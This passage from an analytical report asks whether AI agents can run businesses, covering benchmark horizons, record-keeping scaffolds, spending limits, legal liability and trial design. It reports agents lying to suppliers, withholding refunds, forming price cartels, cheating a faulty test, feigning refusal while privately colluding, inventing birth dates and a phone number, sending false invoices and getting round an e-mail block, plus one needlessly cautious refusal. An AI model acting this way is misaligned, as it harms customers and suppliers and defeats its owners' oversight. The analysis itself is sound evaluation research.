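A business needs a success rate well above 50%. If errors came at a constant rate, a model with a 27-hour horizon at 50% success would have a horizon of about four hours at 90% and 24 minutes at 99%. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR's 80% horizon has grown at about the same pace as its 50% horizon.

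The horizon also measures the difficulty of one connected problem, whereas a shopkeeper's year consists of thousands of small tasks. An agent can check stock and answer e-mail for months without facing anything that would take a person 27 hours, so in this respect running a business may be easier than METR's tasks. The hard part is keeping all the small decisions consistent, which a score on separate tasks barely measures.

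A program can also check the answers to METR's tasks, and an agent can often test its own work before submitting it, but no program can check whether a range of candles suits a shop's neighborhood. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR tried tasks that depend on judgment. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests they reviewed useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. According to Kinniment and colleagues, models are improving on such tasks too, but it is harder to say how quickly.

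Estimates at the long end are also noisy. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR puts Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks and often had to guess how long they would take people. Cheating was also a problem in that set of tasks. Metavert reports that reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

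In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) argues that the gap between such tests and real work is enormous, using data that OpenAI and Google published about AI work inside their companies. A projection from benchmark scores gave the best models a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success on September 1. Naam estimated a horizon of about 12 minutes from OpenAI's data and about 9 minutes from Google's. Part of the gap may come from Naam's method, because the 26.7 hours is projected from a general index of AI ability rather than measured by METR. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible. But even if the true gap is a tenth as large, a benchmark horizon would greatly overstate what an agent can do in a company.

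The trend is still relevant to businesses. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, attributes the growth mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to their mistakes. An agent needs the same abilities to run a shop.

### Records and checklists

Serval's ledger test gives the clearest evidence that records outside the model can help. After changing the model's count, Serval had a program supply the correct count before each new record. The model never returned to the correct count without this reminder, but with it, the model did so within two records in all 20 runs.

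The reminder worked under favorable conditions. It was short, exact and always in the model's context, so it didn't depend on the model looking it up. A shop's scaffold could similarly show the model the bank balance, the stock and the orders still on their way each morning. This is harder for facts that matter only occasionally, such as a lateness policy, because someone has to decide in advance when the model will need them.

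Adding more text can also cause errors. When Serval placed a list of all the codes seen so far before each record, the model made fewer errors with repeats but lost count in every run. Irrelevant text also made it lose count. A scaffold that shows an agent everything it might need could therefore make it worse at routine work, at least with a small model like this one.

Agents are not yet good at designing such records for themselves. Andon Labs' founders told Latent Space that when they let models build their own tools for a business like Vending-Bench, the models made complicated inventory systems they didn't need and didn't improve the tools as they went along. A person can design the records before the business opens without intervening in its decisions, but the results then depend partly on that person's knowledge of shops.

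Checklists have mixed results. Anthropic considers requiring Claudius to do research before every quote one of the most useful changes to its office shop. But when Serval repeated the full rules before every record, the model still made an error with repeats within the first 25 records in all eight runs. Vaid's agents had also received the rule against cheating in their instructions. Requiring a specific action at the moment of decision seems to be much more useful than repeating a rule. It is better still if ordinary software checks that the agent has taken that action, for example by refusing to send a quote until the agent has entered the purchase cost.

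### Spending limits and supervising agents

Spending limits reduce the cost of an agent's worst mistakes, though they don't improve its judgment. In the earlier example, a $500 limit on any contract would cut the expected loss from bad contracts from $1,825 to about $183 a year. The shop with $1,000 in the bank would also survive one bad contract. But the agent would have to pass up good deals above the limit.

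A limit on an agent prevents only the errors it covers. In the newsroom trial, Claudius needed approval to spend more than $80 on an order, but it still gave its stock away because nothing limited how far it could cut prices. An agent can also repeat a small purchase many times, so a shop needs a monthly limit as well as one for each order. An agent may also look for a way around a rule, as Quinn did when its e-mail providers blocked it and it sent invoices instead.

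Supervising agents can be good judges of other agents' work. The AI reviewer in Vaid's study read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Seymour Cash, Claudius's AI chief executive, was far more lenient, but the reviewer had an easier job because it applied one clear rule to code.

But a good reviewer is not enough to prevent the errors. Even after the reviewer had rejected nearly all the cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that saw them in the shared file cheated too. If those submissions had been payments, a reviewer with the power to block them would have stopped almost all of them, while one that could only comment would have stopped few. Keeping rejected work out of the shared file would probably also help.

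Honest colleagues can also reduce cheating by speaking up. With one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 agents in Vaid's teams cheated. One warning in the chat reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. But once the shared file had marked the cheat as accepted, 82% of the agents cheated despite a warning. In a business, a supervisor should therefore object before a bad sale goes through.

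### Better models or a better set-up

Better models have already removed many of these errors, including the early breakdowns in Vending-Bench. Sinha and colleagues found that GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps of their addition task in a single turn, while DeepSeek-V3, which answered without reasoning first, failed at four steps. Mollick (2026) writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the remaining weaknesses of the best models are "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". On this view, the next model won't need the reminders and checklists that an owner might spend months building.

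That is probably right about forgetting a delivery or losing count. In Vaid's experiments, however, the errors came largely from the set-up. The same model, under the same rule against cheating, cheated far more often when its instructions contained one extra sentence about acceptance. The test was also faulty, which made it impossible to pass honestly. An owner who judges an agent only by this month's bank balance may create the same kind of pressure. Claude Opus 5.5 resisted that pressure, but repairing the test is easier than relying on every future model to do the same.

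Other errors come from the task itself. No agent has access to a conversation that took place in person, as with Luna's late employee, or can predict exactly how many sandwiches customers will want on a given day. An agent with a better model would ask more questions and make better guesses, but it would still sometimes order too much bread.

As models improve, owners will also trust them with more. If an agent makes half as many bad purchases but its owner doubles its spending limit, the expected loss may not fall. The agents that ran vending machines managed a few hundred dollars, while Luna managed $100,000 and three employees.

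## Honesty, legal standing and responsibility

An owner who trusts an agent with more money also needs to know how it makes money. In simulations, agents running on several leading models have lied to suppliers, withheld refunds and fixed prices with rivals. Nobody can sue or fine an AI agent, so responsibility falls on a person or company behind it.

### Competing for the same customers

Much of the evidence comes from Vending-Bench Arena, a version of Vending-Bench 2 in which several agents run vending machines at the same location. The agents can e-mail and trade with each other, but Andon Labs scores each one separately. An agent can therefore earn more by undercutting its rivals, or by agreeing with them to keep prices high.

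The agents' instructions strongly emphasize profit. Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the prompt told Claude Opus 4.6 to "do whatever it takes to maximize your bank account balance". The prompt on Andon Labs' benchmark page is milder, but still includes "you will be judged solely on your bank account balance". According to a summary of Anthropic's test report on Claude Mythos Preview, the arena prompt added that "only the most profitable agents will be allowed to continue operating" and that the others would be shut down. These instructions neither tell the agent to lie nor forbid it.

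Opus 4.6 set a new record in February 2026, partly by cheating its customers. Inc. reports that the model offered a customer a $3.50 refund and then decided not to send it. Its year-end review counted "refund avoidance" as a success that had saved hundreds of dollars, according to *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), a repost of a Sky News report. It also falsely told a supplier that it bought from nobody else. In the arena, it recruited three rivals to a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3, and Futurism reports that it steered competitors toward expensive suppliers. When one rival ran short of Kit Kats, Opus 4.6 raised its own price for them by 75%. That price increase is hard bargaining and usually legal, but an agreement between competitors to set prices is illegal in the United States even if the agreed price is reasonable.

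A cartel also gives each member a reason to cheat the others. Reece (2026) quotes an account of a July game in which three agents were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that they all charge at least $2.15, and when the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. Suppose the location sells 30 bottles a day and every customer buys from the cheapest machine. At $2.15, each agent sells ten bottles and earns $6.50 a day. Until the others notice, an agent that drops its price by a cent sells all 30 and earns $19.20 a day.

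Claude Opus 5 went further in the same series of games. It broke 11 agreements, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3, according to TechFeed. After abandoning a deal with Kimi K3, it said nothing for a week while both of Kimi's rivals undercut its prices. It also started a wholesale business unprompted and offered competitors bulk discounts if they let it set their retail prices. It paid only $8.54 in refunds over six games, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Breaking a cartel agreement benefits customers, but it would not have protected the agents' owners in court, because the agreement itself is illegal.

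### How often it happens

The table shows how much conduct varies between models. It combines arena games, solo runs and other simulations, so the rows aren't strictly comparable.

| Model | Price-fixing | Treatment of suppliers and customers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Organized a cartel with three rivals | Lied to suppliers; promised refunds it didn't pay |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Joined cartels, but less often than earlier Claude models | No lies of the earlier kind |
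| GPT-5.5 | Never accepted an offer to collude | Quoted real prices |
| Claude Fable 5 | Started every cartel in five arena games | Lied about a rival quote |
| Claude Opus 5 | Proposed or joined cartels in all six games | Invented rival quotes; ignored complaints |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | None; considered and rejected it about 30 times | Lies to suppliers; refuses refunds |
| GPT-6 Sol | None | Lies to suppliers; keeps goods it was never charged for |
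| Grok 4.7 | None | Lies to suppliers; hides duplicate shipments; refuses most refunds |

Because the numbers of runs are small, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) adds 24 runs of other business simulations to get firmer figures on Fable 5. Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of its 12 runs, and Opus 4.8 in 4 of its 12. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many e-mails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, which gave it more chances to propose a deal. But even after adjusting for this difference, Andon Labs found that Fable 5's rate of e-mails about coordinating was more than double that of Opus 4.8.

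The evidence of lying is stronger, because the researchers could read the models' reasoning. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window or the reasoning shows that the model made the number up on purpose. Opus 5.5, for example, was paying its supplier $1.35 per soda and had asked for $1.00 without success. It then told a competing supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and the new supplier matched that price.

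Yet agents don't need to lie to do well. GPT-6 Astra, which according to Andon Labs never lied, earned more in the solo version than any model in the table. Fable 5 started all the cartels in the arena but lost to both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. An owner who sees only the bank balance therefore can't tell whether an agent is honest. The owner also can't assume that the next version will behave better, because Opus 4.8 was more honest than its predecessors, but Fable 5 and Opus 5 were less honest.

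### Did the models treat it as a game?

If the models knew they were in a simulation, their conduct may be weak evidence of how they would treat real people, because lying is a normal part of some games and a simulated customer loses nothing when an agent withholds a refund. The "whatever it takes" prompt strengthens this objection, since a model could reasonably read it as the rules of a game. Some of the models' reasoning also supports it, as when Fable 5 considered skipping a refund because "customers are part of the simulation anyway".

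But Fable 5 did have limits, and would not commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to make it do so. Early in one run it called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run it planned a price agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". Andon Labs speculates that the model decides which offenses to refuse by how easily someone could detect them. NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing* describes a case in which Fable 5 refused in writing to join a cartel while privately planning to match the others' prices. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, when Opus 4.8 declined to collude, it seemed to do so more from fear of the consequences than on principle. A model that behaves well out of fear might do so only where it expects someone to check.

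TechFeed reports that Lukas Petersson answered the objection by saying nobody has established that models distinguish a benchmark from a real business as reliably as people distinguish a video game from life. There is also some evidence from real businesses, where two of Bottleneck Labs' seven agents sent false invoices to strangers and Mona wrote to Swedish officials under its colleagues' names. These cases show that agents can deceive real people under pressure to get something done, but not that agents in real shops would form cartels.

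Anthropic reported a more favorable result from its own tests, in which Opus 5 deceived less often than other recent Claude models. Both results can be right, because a model may be honest in most situations and still lie when it is competing for survival and only money counts, which is often the case when it runs a business.

*AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* reports that an Andon Labs co-founder thinks even the most advanced models need human supervision in real businesses. This is hard to reconcile with the company's claim that human supervisors provide only an illusion of safety. Both could be true if supervision is necessary now but fails later, once agents make too many decisions for people to check. However, Andon Labs is already selling a platform for running companies without human supervision.

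### What an agent can't do in its own name

A legal person is anyone or anything that can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. People and companies are legal persons, but AI systems are not, and Idaho (in 2022) and Utah (in 2024) passed laws that rule out legal personhood for AI. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a US appeals court held that a machine can't be the author of a copyrighted work, partly because copyright law is written for authors who can own property. If a business sells an agent's designs and no human contributed anything creative to them, competitors can copy those designs without infringing US copyright.

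The next table shows where this matters when someone opens a small business in the United States.

| Step | What an agent can do | What it needs a person or company for |
|---|---|---|
| Registering a company | Prepare the documents | Someone with legal capacity to form it |
| Getting a tax number | Fill in the form | A "responsible party", who must be a human being |
| Opening a bank account | Collect the paperwork | A named account holder, and for a company, a human who controls it |
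| Signing a lease | Find the site and negotiate | A tenant the landlord can sue for unpaid rent |
| Hiring | Advertise, interview and choose | An employer who owes the wages and payroll taxes |

US banks must verify who their customers are, so they ask a company to name one individual with significant responsibility for running it and anyone who owns 25% or more. A company that Andon Labs controls presumably held the bank accounts of the fifteen businesses in MMM-Bench. Andon Labs also signed the leases for its San Francisco shop and, according to Distill Intelligence's news page on the company, for its Stockholm café.

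Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no human reviewed the terms. The contract binds the people or companies that use the software. If a shop's agent orders 3,000 gloves by e-mail, the shop's owner generally has to pay for them.

The word "agent" can mislead because in law it means a person with authority to act for someone else, while the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency* treats computer programs as tools of the people who use them. An employer can sometimes get out of a contract by showing that the employee who made it had no authority to do so. That argument is harder to make for an owner who connected a program to a company bank card and told it to make purchases.

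If Andon Labs had authorized GPT-6.2 Astra to accept websites' terms of service, its refusal to do so was therefore more cautious than necessary. The company would have been the party to the agreement. The made-up birth dates that Gemini 4 Neon entered are a different matter, because an agent has no date of birth. When a form asks for the account holder's date of birth, an agent can truthfully complete it only with the details of a real person who has agreed to hold the account.

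### A company without human members

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, proposed a way around these limits in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014). His proposal uses the limited liability company (LLC), a common American form for small businesses. An LLC's owners, called members, can write most of the company's rules in an operating agreement.

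First, a person sets up an LLC and becomes its only member. The operating agreement then requires the company to do whatever a particular piece of software decides. Finally, the founder withdraws. The company still exists and can own property and sign contracts, but no human owns it and the software controls its actions. Under this plan, the software acts through a company that is a legal person, without becoming one itself.

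The plan depends on the LLC surviving after its last member leaves. Under the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model law that a number of states have adopted, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern reads this as a default that the operating agreement can change. He has also suggested that two LLCs could own each other, so that each would always have a member.

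Matthew Scherer disputes that reading in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2019), arguing that current LLC law doesn't give AI systems this kind of control. His doubts seem reasonable, because legislators wrote these rules for companies whose members die or leave, and a judge might well refuse to extend them to a company designed never to have members. Wyoming has let software manage certain LLCs since 2021, but those LLCs still need at least one member.

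Lynn LoPucki, in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), accepts that companies run by software with no human owner are possible and considers them dangerous. The threat of prison can't deter software, and a criminal could set up one of these companies and leave no owner for the police to find. LoPucki also doubts that states would close the loophole that allows them, since states compete with each other for registration fees. If a company with $1,000 in the bank causes $50,000 of damage, its victims can recover at most $1,000 from it. The same is true of many small companies with human owners, but courts can sometimes make an owner pay if they have abused the company form.

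Even if Bayern's reading is right, the company would have trouble doing business. It needs a human as its responsible party for tax purposes, and it has to tell the tax authority within 60 days if that person changes. Its bank will ask for the name of a human who controls it. The founder could stay on in those roles, but would then be the first person the authorities contacted, which would defeat much of the purpose of leaving.

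### Who answers for what

The best-known ruling on what an AI system tells customers is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares for people traveling after a death in the family. The chatbot wrongly answered that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket, and Air Canada refused him the reduction. The airline argued before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that a company is responsible for all the information on its website. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

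A small-claims decision from one Canadian province doesn't bind other courts, but California has since put a similar principle into law. Since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself in a California court by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It can still argue that it could not have foreseen the harm or that something else caused it. A customer cheated by an agent might therefore sue the shop's owner, Andon Labs and the model's developer together. The defendants' contracts with each other would then affect who finally pays.

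The lies that agents told in the simulations could also lead to lawsuits. In *Kabatchnick v. Hanover-Elm* (1952), the highest court in Massachusetts allowed a tenant to sue a landlord who had invented a rival offer to get a higher rent. An agent that invents a lower quote to get cheaper soda deceives a supplier in much the same way, although few suppliers would sue over a sum as small as 35 cents a can.

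When an American employer withholds payroll taxes and doesn't pass them on, the tax authority can recover the full amount personally from any responsible person who acted willfully, which can include the owner. Courts have treated reckless disregard of the risk of nonpayment as willful. An owner who gave an agent control of the payroll and ignored the tax authority's letters would have a weak defense.

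Food law is stricter still. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the president of a national supermarket chain after inspectors found rats in one of its warehouses. He had delegated the cleaning, but he had the authority to fix the problem, and the prosecution did not have to prove intent. EU law, which applies to the café in Stockholm, places the duty on the "food business operator", which must be a natural or legal person. Mona can throw out spoiled tomatoes, but if someone had served them, the authorities would have dealt with the company.

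### The employer behind an AI manager

As the legal employer of Luna's staff, Andon Labs owes them their wages even if the shop's account is empty, and it is responsible for how Luna treats them. California law generally lets an employer dismiss someone without giving a reason, so dismissing Luna's late clerk carried little legal risk. The pay gap between Luna's male and female staff was riskier. If a woman showed that she was paid less for substantially similar work, Andon Labs would have to justify the difference by something like seniority, merit or experience, and the fact that an AI set the pay would not be enough.

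In October 2025, new California regulations made clear that the state's bans on job discrimination apply to decisions made with automated systems, and required employers to keep the relevant records for four years. That month, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have prohibited employers from relying only on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. California also has a law against using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity, but it covers only attempts to sell something or influence a vote. It doesn't cover job interviews, so it doesn't apply to Luna's failure to tell some applicants that it was an AI.

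Swedish workers have more protection. An employer in Sweden needs an objective reason to dismiss someone, and EU data protection law generally gives people the right not to have a machine alone make decisions that seriously affect them. There are exceptions, but even then an employee must usually be able to have a human review the case. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court held that a credit score can count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. By the same reasoning, a manager who signed whatever dismissals Mona recommended might not satisfy the rule.

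### When agents fix prices

Price-fixing carries the heaviest penalties. Under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, a company can be fined up to $100 million, and an individual can go to prison for up to ten years. Using software to fix prices is not a defense. In 2015, David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon's marketplace, pleaded guilty to agreeing on prices with competitors and using algorithms to carry out the deal.

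The law requires an agreement, though. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), a federal appeals court ruled in favor of Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same pricing software, because each hotel's decision to buy it was not an agreement with the others. Independently matching a rival's price is also generally legal. Fable 5's plan to refuse the cartel and match its prices anyway might therefore have been lawful, despite the intention behind it. The agents that proposed a minimum price by e-mail and had it accepted left written evidence of an agreement.

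In Topkins's case, humans made the agreement and software carried it out. A case where an agent made the deal without its owner's knowledge would be harder to decide, and the law on this appears to be unsettled. Criminal convictions for price-fixing normally require intent, so an owner who knew nothing would be more likely to face a civil suit, where victims can claim three times their losses. It would be odd to let a company keep the profit from its agent's good bargains but disown the illegal ones. Published tests now show models making such deals, so owners can less easily claim to be surprised.

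### Responsibility and autonomous operation

Under these rules, an agent can still make every ordinary business decision. A person can register the company, open the account and then leave the agent alone. For the purpose of judging the agent's ability, the business would be autonomous, though not in law. However, Andon Labs went beyond formalities and made an important business decision when it chose the building on Union Street before Luna had decided what to sell.

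The person who signs may have to pay for an agent's false promises or unpaid taxes, so they also have a strong reason to monitor it and will probably want to approve anything expensive. Andon Labs' rule is to step in only for illegal or unethical decisions, but somebody has to read every decision to apply it. That person will find it hard to leave the merely foolish ones alone.

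## What a real-world experiment must show to count as evidence

A person who monitors an agent and corrects its worst decisions can keep the business from failing. An outsider who sees only the final bank balance can't tell whether the agent or its helper was responsible. The same problem arises if rent is paid from another account, friends of the project buy from the business, or the business gets lucky.

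*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis et al., 2026) provides a partial standard for judging such experiments. It surveys trials in which agents do long, messy tasks in the real world, and recommends that experimenters define what they are measuring, rehearse, monitor the agent as it works, record human interventions, publish the logs and report costs. Almost every trial in the survey fell short on at least one of these points. A business trial has to meet further requirements because its result also depends on customers, competitors and the time of year.

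### A claim, the full costs and a log

The claim "AI agents can run a business" is too vague to test, so experimenters should publish a more specific one before the first sale. It should name the kind of business, the starting money, the period and the result that counts as success. Otherwise the experimenters can wait for the results and then pick whichever measure looks best, such as revenue, margin, conversion rate or the best week. If ten unrelated measures each have a 5% chance of looking good by luck, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will.

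The agent Tally publicly set a target of turning $100 into $10,000 in 60 days. By day 15 it had earned nothing, and in Running Unattended's *Week 2 of an AI-run business* (2026) it called the target out of reach and forecast between $0 and $500 for the remaining 45 days. Because the target was public, nobody can later present $300 of sales as a success.

Experimenters should also list every business they start. If a thousand people try an agent-run business and ten make money by luck, those ten are the most likely to write about it.

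The standard should include full-cost profit because unpaid help can make almost any business look profitable. ClawBeat's *An OpenClaw Agent ‘Made $8K/mo.’ A Human Closed All 17 Clients* (2026) summarizes an analysis of one such claim. The agent sent 350 postcards to possible clients, which cost about $20 in model usage and $400 in postage. A human salesperson closed all 17 deals, and an existing marketing agency did the work. Deducting only the agent's costs makes the business seem to keep about 95% of its first $8,000.

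Leaving out the cost of running the model can be just as misleading. Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 to develop a simple iPhone app and publish it in the App Store. The agent built a breathing-exercise app and submitted it in about 45 minutes, for $25. It then spent around $975 over ten days checking whether Apple had made a decision. Partway through, it handed the checks to sub-agents and shortened its notes, unprompted, which cut its running cost from $35 an hour to $3. Running nonstop for a 30-day month would cost $25,200 at the first rate and $2,160 at the second, and most small shops couldn't afford either. Tally's accounts leave this cost out. Tally had spent none of its $100 after 52 work sessions, so its owner evidently pays for the model.

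The App Store trial also shows what a good log of interventions looks like. People stepped in five times, four times because of Apple's rules or a software crash and once because the agent forgot where to find its login details. Kapoor and colleagues don't count the first four against the agent, because they want to know the most an agent can achieve under good conditions. That makes sense for an early warning about new abilities. But an owner who has to restart crashed software is still working for the business, so a business trial should log every intervention with its reason and length, and charge the business for the time.

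The log should include approvals even when the reviewer changes nothing. A reviewer who approves 99 orders and blocks one may have prevented the only order that would have ruined the shop. The log should also include requests for help that nobody answered. Tally publishes its unanswered requests. It couldn't list its products on the online store it had picked because the store blocks automated browsers at sign-up and Tally's owner had not replied on Slack since day 2.

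The agent's instructions shouldn't penalize it for asking for help. In the App Store trial, Kapoor and colleagues told the agent that avoidable requests would count against it, and it made up a phone number for Apple's form. They suspect that their instructions encouraged this. They noticed the fake number only when they read the logs, and Apple had approved the app anyway.

Few agent-run businesses publish enough for outsiders to check what the agent did. Zinner (2026), in *We Went Looking for the Agentic Web*, searched for operations in which an agent held a continuing job, made decisions with consequences and left a record that outsiders could inspect, and found only a handful. Most of the rest called themselves autonomous but published no history of their decisions or mistakes.

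### Sales that would have happened anyway

Revenue should exclude sales that depend on the experiment. A customer who buys a candle because an AI chose it may not buy a second one. Purchases by employees, investors and friends may be genuine, as when Anthropic's staff bought snacks from Claudius, but they don't show that the business could attract other customers.

The simplest way to limit novelty revenue is to keep the names of the businesses secret until the trial ends. Andon Labs links to all fifteen MMM-Bench websites from its results page. The links couldn't affect the twelve sales already counted, but they would make later sales hard to interpret, since readers might order out of curiosity. Researchers can keep the names secret without deceiving customers, because a website can disclose in its terms that an AI runs it, and the agent can answer truthfully when a customer asks.

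If a business is already famous, the experimenters can record how each buyer arrived and ask why they bought. If a shop takes $1,000 in a month, including $400 from people who followed links in news articles and $100 from staff, only the other $500 counts as evidence. Repeat purchases after several months are even better evidence.

Sales are better evidence when buyers have no particular reason to care who made the product. Tally moved toward such buyers in its second week, when it compared 27 ideas and switched from products for people interested in agents to visual effects for video games. Two strangers opened a $6 checkout but left without paying. If they had paid, the $12 would have been better evidence than a much larger sum from the guide.

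### How much fifteen failures can prove

None of the fifteen businesses in MMM-Bench made a profit. If each had the same probability *p* of success and the results were independent, the chance of fifteen failures was (1 − *p*)^15. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%. For *n* businesses without a success, it is

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Businesses with no success | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
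|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 15 | 18% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |

All fifteen businesses failed, but that is compatible with a success rate of up to about 18%. Each model ran only five businesses, so the upper limit for any one model is about 45%. Even Gemini 4 Neon, which lost the most, might succeed 40% of the time.

If some businesses had better prospects than others, the 18% bound still holds for their average odds of success, because unequal odds make a complete run of failures less likely than equal odds with the same average. But we can no longer infer much from it about any particular business.

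Independence is the more doubtful assumption. All fifteen businesses opened on the same day under the same rules, and five at a time shared a model, with the same habits and blind spots. Statisticians often adjust for this by replacing *n* with a smaller effective number,

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*),

where *m* is the number of businesses per model and *ρ* is the correlation between the results of two businesses with the same model. If *ρ* is 0.2, the fifteen businesses are worth about eight independent ones, and the upper bound rises to 30%. If businesses with the same model always succeed or fail together, there are really only three results, and the bound is 63%.

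All these figures concern the chance of a profit within 77 hours. They can't be used to work out the chance that a business would be viable after a year, which could be higher or lower.

A few sales provide little more evidence than none. An agent called Olivia reports two sales and $54 of revenue in ten weeks, in Craft's *I am an autonomous AI agent. 10 weeks. 2 sales. $54*. If sales arrive at random, a 95% confidence interval for the expected number in ten weeks runs from 0.24 to 7.2. At $27 each, that is about $7 to $195 in revenue. The log doesn't include costs, but even $195 in ten weeks would hardly support a business.

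A single demonstration also can't reveal a low success rate. Kapoor and colleagues point out that one success under favorable conditions shows that something is possible, but is little evidence of what a typical attempt would produce.

### Enough time for things to go wrong

By the same formula, twelve months without a serious error leave a 95% upper bound of 22% on the chance of one in any month. At that rate, the agent would have only a 5% chance of going another year without one. Bringing the bound below 1% a month takes about 300 months without a serious error, which 25 businesses could provide in a year.

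This calculation generously assumes that the risk is the same every month and that errors are independent. A gift shop probably makes its worst mistakes in December, and 25 businesses using the same model may all fall for the same trick.

A trial needs to last at least a full year to cover every season. A longer trial is also more likely to include a supplier's bankruptcy. If a shop has five suppliers, each with a 10% chance of going bankrupt in a year, the chance that at least one does is 41% over a year but less than 0.5% over 77 hours. Running more businesses at once raises the chance of seeing a bankruptcy, but a trial held over three days in early December still wouldn't test the agent in summer.

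Dishonest customers and suppliers also take time to find a new business, so experimenters shouldn't rely on meeting them by chance. *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026) tests agents that buy data for a client with their own wallets. When a seller asked for a second payment for data the agent had already bought, agents paid again in 52 of 108 cases (48%). Transfers settle immediately, so an agent that notices the mistake later can't undo it. The benchmark included dishonest sellers on purpose, so the 48% measures how often agents fall for the trick, not how often they would encounter it. If a shop pays suppliers $4,000 a month and receives false requests worth 5% of that amount, an agent that paid 48% of them would lose the shop $96 a month.

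Profit also leaves out the harm that an agent's errors do to other people. Bottleneck Labs' seven agents sent 2,797 e-mails and spent $360 on transactions. If each e-mail took its recipient 20 seconds to read and delete, the recipients lost about 15.5 hours in total. At $30 an hour, that time is worth about $466, which is more than the agents spent but doesn't appear in their accounts. The harm from false invoices or a forged message to an official is harder to put in dollars, so experimenters should count such incidents separately and not subtract them from profit.

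Experimenters also have to find out about harmful actions in time to stop them. Bottleneck Labs stopped two of its agents only after it noticed recipients' complaints. Kapoor and colleagues recommend having a second agent review the first agent's actions as they happen. Such a monitor can block a harmful action without compromising the trial, as long as it doesn't suggest a better action.

Experimenters also have to decide whether to tell the agents that they are being tested. Kapoor and colleagues told theirs. They argue that an agent that completes a task has shown it can do it, whether or not it knows about the test, but that this knowledge is more likely to distort tests of conduct. A business trial measures both ability and conduct, so the instructions should describe the business and its owner truthfully without presenting the trial as a benchmark. A capable model may still guess that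 it is being tested.

### Scores that reward the wrong behavior

Ranking businesses by profit after three days rewards doing nothing, as GPT-6.2 Astra's first place in MMM-Bench shows. A business that buys ads or equipment will look worse at first than one that doesn't, even if the spending is sensible.

A ranking by revenue has the opposite fault, because it rewards spending that loses money. Claude Fable 5.2 brought in about 41 cents for every dollar it spent. At that rate, spending the full $5,000 across its five businesses would have almost tripled its revenue score, to around $2,040, while losing $2,960. Agents can also buy revenue directly, as Saul tried to do with its paid app testers in Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*. In its later trial, Bottleneck Labs rightly excluded the $5 that one agent paid itself.

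For a long trial, a better score is the share of businesses that pass a fixed test, such as making a profit after all costs over twelve months, counting only sales to customers with no connection to the project. An idle business with no sales fails this test, as does one that spends more to get sales than it earns from them. A small loss scores the same as a large one, so the agent has no reason to stop early just to protect its rank.

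A short trial can't use this test, because few businesses would pass it whoever ran them. It can instead use the contribution margin and conversion rate to measure what each visitor is worth, and compare this with what each visitor costs. The experimenters should require a minimum number of visitors, say 300, before scoring a business, so that an agent that stops after 25 clicks gets no score instead of first place. At the price Fable seems to have paid, 300 clicks would cost about $790, which fits within a $1,000 budget. A page that converts 4% of visitors would almost certainly make several sales from 300 visitors.

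Under such a measure, closing a hopeless business would not count against an agent. The agent could report the result, return the remaining money and start something else. The owner would know why it stopped, which they couldn't learn from a score of −$18.

### What human businesses achieve

US official statistics provide a rough yardstick for survival. *Small Business Failure Rates in 2024* (Van Dyke, 2025) reports that 79.6% of new businesses survive their first year and 50.6% their first five. About a third last ten years, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *34.7 percent of business establishments born in 2013 were still operating* (2024). The five-year survival rate was similar for firms founded in March 2019, at 51.6% (Rim, 2025, *Half of new US companies disappear within 5 years*).

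About 20% of businesses close in their first year, and an average of about 11% of the remaining ones close in each of the next four years. A trial covering a business's first year would therefore include the year with the highest closure rate, but most closures happen later.

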